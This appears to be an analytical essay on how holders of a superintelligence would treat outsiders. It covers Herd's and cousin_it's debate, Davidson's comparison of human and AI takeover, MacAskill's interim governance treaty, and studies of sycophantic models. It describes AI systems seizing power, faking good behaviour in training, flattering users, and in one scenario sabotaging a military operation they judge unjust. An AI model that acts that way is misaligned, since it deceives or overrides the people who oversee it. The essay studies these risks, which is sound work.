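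Herd thinks a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would probably treat people well. He argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that rulers have behaved worse than that largely because they were in danger. A king who lost his throne could lose his family too, so he struck first at anyone who might take it. He also needed his subjects' money, and his courtiers told him what they thought he wanted to hear. A ruler without rivals would have nothing to fear, and he could ask his AI for the truth and have it make everyone rich. Herd thinks competition for power corrupts people and that secure power "probably purifies" them, so he expects such a ruler to grow kinder over the decades.

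He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1–10% under the people most likely to gain control. He says this is a guess, and he found almost nobody who had studied the question.

Cousin_it expects outsiders to fare worse as the gap in power grows. Leopold II was good to Belgians while his agents terrorised the Congolese, so his character cannot explain the difference. Outsiders could suffer even if a ruler with superintelligence didn't need their labour. The early United States hardly needed Native Americans' labour, yet it drove them off their land. A ruler with land to spare might keep some for his favourite creatures, but these might not be people, since he could design new creatures that he liked better. If he set out to do good, he might impose his religion on everyone. He would also choose an AI that agreed with him, and might come to feel that other people were less important or less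 real. If several holders of superintelligence competed, those who used the fewest resources on ordinary people would have the most left for the contest, so the kind ones would lose.

| Point in dispute | What Herd needs to be true | What cousin_it needs to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Why past rulers were cruel | Mostly fear, rivalry, greed and bad information | Mostly that their victims could do nothing about it |
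| The ruler's goodwill | It outweighs his ill will, and stays that way | It is too weak to protect people who have no power over him |
| Advice | He hears the truth and listens | He picks an AI that tells him he is right |
| The passing of time | He keeps an open mind | His views harden or drift |
| Rivals | None are left | Some are left, for the argument about kind holders losing |

The argument about competition no longer applies if there is a single holder. But competition could still decide who that holder is, and the winner may be whoever cared least about ordinary people.

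We can't settle the rest from history, because no ruler has ever been as safe as Herd imagines. Experiments offer some evidence for both sides. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of self, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. People in such experiments have only a little power, and only briefly, but the result suggests that a ruler's character at the start would matter a great deal.

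Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until he died in 2006, faced fewer checks than most rulers. He had gas to sell and had crushed the opposition. He gave citizens free gas, water and electricity, which cost him little. He also dismissed about 15,000 health workers and ordered hospitals outside the capital to close. He named January after himself and April after his mother, and made his own book part of the driving test. Herd could fairly answer that Niyazov was never secure, since gunmen apparently attacked his motorcade in 2002.

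The Indian emperor Ashoka is a better case for Herd. In about 260 BC he conquered Kalinga, killing 100,000 people by his own count, and then had his remorse carved on rocks across his empire. He renounced further conquest and paid for medical care for people and animals, including beyond his borders. But in the inscription about his remorse he also warned the forest peoples that he could still punish them, and he appointed officials to spread his moral teaching. The evidence for his change of heart is mainly his own public statements.

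### Cheap generosity and cheap control

A ruler who can make everyone rich without giving anything up needs very little goodwill to do it. The toy score used earlier to compare holders shows this when every cost is set to zero. A holder with a concern of 0.01 and no demand for conformity scores free provision at 0.10, control at 0.05 and leaving people alone at 0.03, so it chooses stewardship.

But control also comes to require few resources. If the same holder has a demand for conformity of 0.01, control scores 0.15 and free provision 0.12, so the holder chooses custody. If a ruler had a mild opinion about how people should dress, one he would never have spent money to enforce before, everyone would dress that way.

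Cousin_it doubts that people have even the small amount of goodwill Herd's argument requires. Rich countries leave people homeless when they could easily house them, and he takes this as an upper limit on how good people are by nature. Herd replies that a hundredth of a vastly larger economy would make everyone better off than anyone has ever been. Homelessness is weak evidence against Herd's view, since housing people costs taxpayers money and Herd's ruler would give up nothing. But it suggests that most people care only a little about strangers, and even a small wish to control them could easily outweigh that.

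Herd also includes more than stewardship in the good or very good outcomes to which he gives a 90–99% probability. He would count a world locked into traditional values as fairly good if everyone in it were happy. He also thinks a ruler might have the AI make everyone admire him, and that this need not do much harm. By the four questions for recognising custody, people in both worlds are in custody, because they cannot refuse and somebody else has decided what is good for them. The remaining 1–10% is therefore an estimate of horror, and the chance of custody could be much higher.

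One critic made the related point that kind rulers would not torture anybody but would give people "incentives" to improve. Herd answered that the incentives could be pleasant, making life more enjoyable for those who behaved better, though he wasn't sure anyone should design such a thing. The critic replied that this was exactly the danger.

Abundance would not satisfy people's desire to outrank others, either. David Althaus, the fanaticism essay's lead author, agrees that status contests could become more common as scarcity declines. He also expects disagreements to be less about how to create jobs and more about what people value most.

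### Boards, electorates and believers

Herd's argument that a ruler improves depends on nobody being able to remove him. Boards and elections protect people because the leader knows they can remove him, so the argument applies to a firm or a democracy only after those checks have failed.

While those checks work, outsiders depend on the leader being replaced rather than on his personal growth. A board can dismiss a cruel chief executive without waiting decades for him to mature. It can also dismiss a generous one who gives away too much of the shareholders' money. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because averaging several people's wishes makes a monster's wishes unlikely to prevail. A board has that advantage if its members can overrule the chief executive, but averaging their wishes won't change the goal if they all want a higher share price.

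Electorates change their minds, sometimes by a lot. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Part of that change came from older people dying and younger ones replacing them. If a superintelligence greatly extended lives, opinion might change more slowly.

Elections might also stop mattering without any coup. Rose Hadshar of Forethought raises this possibility in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, where she doubts that checks which evolved to work at human speed will carry over to AI. She imagines candidates competing to offer voters the nicest material gifts while a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears. Citizens might live well and see no reason to object. Foreigners would notice the change first, because voters already pay least attention to foreign policy.

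Herd's theory fits fanatical movements least well. He asks whether anybody could hold a grudge for centuries, and expects that most people who reflect long enough will come to want others to be free and happy. *David Althaus's Shortform* calls it plausible that some fanatics would regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil. Adding more people to the group doesn't help much here. Members of a movement's inner circle are usually there because they share its creed, so averaging their wishes preserves it. Many fanatics do lose their faith, but colleagues who keep theirs may see them as traitors.

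### When one kind of holder becomes another

A holder may also change from one kind of organisation into another. Imagine that an American firm builds a superintelligence, the government takes over the firm, a movement wins control of the government, and the movement later mellows. The toy score can show how ordinary Americans and foreigners fare at each of these four stages, with the original costs restored and the weights, as before, invented.

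| Who holds the AI | Weights | Americans | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Concern 0.1 for everyone | Neglect | Neglect |
| The government | Concern 1 for Americans and 0.1 for foreigners; controlling foreigners is worth an extra 3 because it stops them building a rival AI | Stewardship | Custody |
| The movement | Concern 1 and demand for conformity 1 for everyone | Custody | Custody |
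| The movement, grown pragmatic | Concern 1 and demand for conformity 0.5 for everyone | Stewardship | Stewardship |

When the US government takes over the firm, Americans gain and foreigners lose. A hospital in Nairobi that had bought the firm's medical AI would need the government's approval to keep it. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, point out that if an AI carries the values of one company, a government might reasonably see that company as a threat to national security and nationalise it. A firm that trained its AI to treat foreigners and citizens equally could therefore provoke a takeover that ended the policy.

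When a movement captures a state, insiders can quickly become outsiders. The Nazis won a third of the vote in Germany's last free election, in November 1932. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by late March parliament had given his cabinet the power to make laws alone. In April the government began to dismiss Jewish civil servants. German Jews, who had voted in that election, lost their citizenship in 1935. Most officials stayed in their jobs and served the new government much as they had served the old one. An AI that obeyed whoever was lawfully chancellor would have done the same, and no official's conscience or slowness would have hindered the government.

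China's Communist Party since Mao is the best-known case of a movement growing pragmatic in office. Under Mao, the party forced farmers into communes and hunted for class enemies in schools and families. Within a few years of his death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping had let farmers sell part of their crops and had invited in foreign companies. The party also stopped caring about much of what people wore, bought and sang. Nearly 800 million people have since escaped extreme poverty, according to the World Bank.

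The Chinese Communist Party never gave up control, and it remained harsh on matters it still cared about. It limited most couples to one child from 1980 until 2015. Its army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, to end the Beijing protests of 1989. Since 2017 it has detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. So a pragmatic movement can leave most people alone and still hold some groups in severe custody.

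Superintelligence would weaken most of what made the party change. Mao's death removed the man who would have resisted reform, whereas a ruler with superintelligent medicine might not die. The party needed its farmers' output, and hunger had shown that communes did not produce enough. A holder whose AI grew the food would never learn this way, because the harvest would come in even if its doctrine were wrong about human nature. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview of this research, warns that AI could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any in the past. Control is therefore most likely to change hands in the early years, and whoever holds it after that may keep it.

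### Government with an expiry date

William MacAskill's answer is to keep the early arrangements temporary. He and Hadshar argue in a Forethought note that if the first AGI project might turn into a world government, its members should agree to govern it under interim rules and renegotiate them after a set number of years. People know very little about how to govern a world with superintelligence, and they would do it better after more thought and with AGI's help.

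MacAskill's draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), sets the deadline at five years after the development of AGI or 2045, whichever comes sooner. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the AI's basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10% of the equity, get cheap but restricted access to the AI, and receive a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty.

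His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set it up in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the Americans 60.1% of the votes. The allies accepted this partly because the Americans promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. An American company also lost its role as manager of the system.

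This precedent is encouraging because a dominant country kept a promise to become less dominant. But the United States still needed ground stations in other countries to make its satellites useful, and it hoped to win those countries' sympathy in its contest with the Soviet Union. A holder of superintelligence would need no such help by the time the deadline arrived.

Time limits on power have often failed when the people in power no longer needed anyone's consent. The German law that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament was due to expire in 1937. A parliament of his own supporters renewed it twice, and he then extended it himself. China's 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, largely because of what Mao had done while ruling without a limit. In 2018 the legislature removed the limit by 2,958 votes to 2.

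The draft treaty therefore backs its deadline with physical safeguards. Half the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model, and using the model would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Like Bostrom's cryptographic keys, these safeguards would work only until a member could build an AI without them.

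If the deadline passes without a new agreement, the strongest member can stall if the old rules continue, but has to bargain if its authority lapses. A firm might accept a deadline in return for a licence to operate, and a government in return for its allies' chips. A movement that believes it already has the final truth would find it hard to promise to reconsider in 2045. Outsiders would benefit from renegotiation only if they took part or some member spoke for them.

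### The kind of person who seizes power

Herd gives most people in high positions the benefit of the doubt. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, is more worried about how they got there. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, January 2025), he compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse.

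He first compares AI with the average person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers mostly reward AI for being helpful, honest and kind, and can watch it far more closely than parents or police can watch a person. He found the chatbots of the time more patient and less selfish than people. Someone who would seize the world, he adds, is more likely than the average person to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous (traits psychologists call the dark triad), and may want revenge or enjoy cruelty.

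This selection effect can be large. If 2% of potential rulers are sadists, and sadists are ten times as likely as the others to seize power, then the share of sadists among those who do so is

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six, which is well above the top of Herd's range. The numbers are invented. The effect is also weaker for somebody who gains control without seizing it. A president whose officials take over an AI firm went through an election, and a chief executive may only have been running the right company at the right time. How a holder came by its power is therefore worth knowing, whatever type of holder it is. Davidson agrees with Herd on one point, that many bad people behave badly to get ahead and might stop once there was nothing left to gain.

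The same filter applies to AI. If an AI has seized power, its training has gone wrong. Davidson thinks the training may have failed mainly to make the AI accept human control, and that its other values could still be fairly good. He admits that developers may come to train AI mostly on automated tasks, which reward getting things done more than kindness. Developers have since moved a long way in that direction. An AI trained this way might use the world for projects that nobody would value.

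Critics challenged Davidson most on whether the AI would have good values. In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued that Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. If it is hard, an AI that takes over is likely to have bad values as well as being disobedient. Others noted that networks often learn something other than what their trainers intended. One trained to recognise tumours learned to recognise the rulers in the photographs instead. A clever AI would also behave well in training whatever its goals, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of good values.

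The other main objection concerned extinction. Hardly any human ruler wants to be the last person alive, since most of what people want, from love to fearful obedience, comes from other people. An AI doesn't need people for these things. One participant doubted that this difference would save anyone, because a dictator could replace people with AI companions who were funnier, kinder and better looking. Another replied that most rulers would still prefer human company, and that people in even a miserable world could hope for change, which extinction would rule out.

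### A bad ruler or a disobedient AI as custodian

People who will be outsiders either way have a practical reason to make the comparison, because they may have to decide whether to help a holder they distrust keep control of its AI.

| | A cruel or self-obsessed person | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Need for people | Wants admirers, company or servants | Probably none |
| Concern | Weak, and negative towards enemies | Unpredictable, perhaps a remnant of its training |
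| Demand for conformity | Often strong | Whatever its goals happen to require |
| Most likely harm | Custody, and punishment for some | Death, or neglect in whatever space is left |

The choice depends on how much worse punishment is than death. If an ordinary life in custody is worth 1, death 0 and a life of punishment −x, a bad ruler who keeps 95% of outsiders in custody and punishes 5% scores 0.95 − 0.05x. An AI that kills 70% and keeps 30% in custody scores 0.30, so the ruler is better for outsiders as long as x is less than 13. Someone who thinks a life of punishment is a hundred times as bad as a life in custody is good should prefer the AI, and one of Davidson's commenters said that death could be preferable to what some people would do with power. A different guess about extinction would change the threshold a lot.

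*New 80k problem profile* reports that some critics reject the comparison between human and AI takeovers, because most takeovers would involve both and most of the future's value would be lost either way. The first objection is a real difficulty, since a ruler who does whatever his AI suggests is hardly in charge. But even if most of the future's value is lost either way, captivity and extinction are not equally bad for the people who would be held captive.

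### An adviser that argues, flatters or refuses

An obedient AI can still influence its holder, because people often don't know exactly what they want until someone helps them work it out. A president who asks her AI what to do about a hostile country may have no plan in mind. MacAskill and Davidson argue that an AI that looks for solutions acceptable to both sides and questions reckless ideas could affect many such decisions. It might help outsiders most by describing how a decision looks to them.

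Rulers have often gone without such advice. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan province promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the province's meat production in a year. He met the target by slaughtering breeding stock and dairy cows and buying meat from other regions. This ruined the province's farms, and he killed himself the following year. Herd uses this story to argue that much of the suffering under dictators came from bad information, and that a competent AI would correct it.

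But an AI can get every fact right and still flatter. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Given 2,000 accounts of quarrels in which online readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. A superintelligence might well tell a ruler that he had been right to imprison the people who complained, even though it would not tell him that meat production had tripled when it hadn't.

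In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who got a flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a non-flattering one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering AI mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these effects. If a ruler's AI flatters in the same way, it will mention outsiders less often.

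People may dislike an accurate AI even when the alternative is not especially flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave users one of four versions of the same model. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most flattering one 9%. Yet users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and they did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one. How often people changed their opinions did not differ detectably between versions, which suggests that an honest adviser might annoy a ruler without persuading him.

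These conversations were short. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of personal advice with 1,364 participants. Those who talked to a flattering AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, mainly because they felt it understood them. The effect was small, and the study didn't include rulers. But a ruler would have more time with his AI and fewer friends who dared to disagree with him.

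Herd believes a ruler would have to ask a superintelligence for flattery and would remember having asked, which would make it hard to deceive himself. He also concedes that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this would lead them to ask for flattery. Whoever controls the AI might also prefer a flatterer because an AI that argues is slower to use, and its objections could leak and embarrass him. He may also suspect that an adviser who disagrees is loyal to its makers. Cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic not limit the government's use of Claude as a sign of what rulers want. A movement might treat an AI that questioned its doctrine as a heretic, while a firm's directors or a president's rivals might insist on a candid one because they wanted to know what the leader would rather not hear.

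Refusing an order does more than arguing against it, and an AI that refuses breaks the assumption that it will obey. MacAskill and Davidson recall the Soviet coup of 1991, which collapsed after commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. An AI could refuse in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review).

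The instruction lasts only as long as the people who can change it choose to keep it. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the document doesn't say who may amend it or who has to approve the changes. An essay in Lawfare argues that the company that builds and configures the model holds the real power, and that calling Claude a good person hides this. No one could retrain the commanders in Moscow overnight, but a holder that controls an AI's training can remove its scruples or switch to a model without them.

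MacAskill and Davidson describe how that might happen. A company trains an AI with an excellent character, and the armed forces adopt it. The AI concludes, reasonably, that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president calls it a dangerous ideological weapon and replaces it with a competitor's model that only follows orders, so the next unjust operation would meet no resistance from the AI.

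They suggest settling the limits in advance with the people who hold power, an approach they call "compromise alignment". The AI would follow orders except in cases that a broad coalition had agreed on, and outsiders could check that it had been trained that way. A government is most likely to accept such limits while it fears that somebody else's AI might come first, because the same limits would protect it if that happened.
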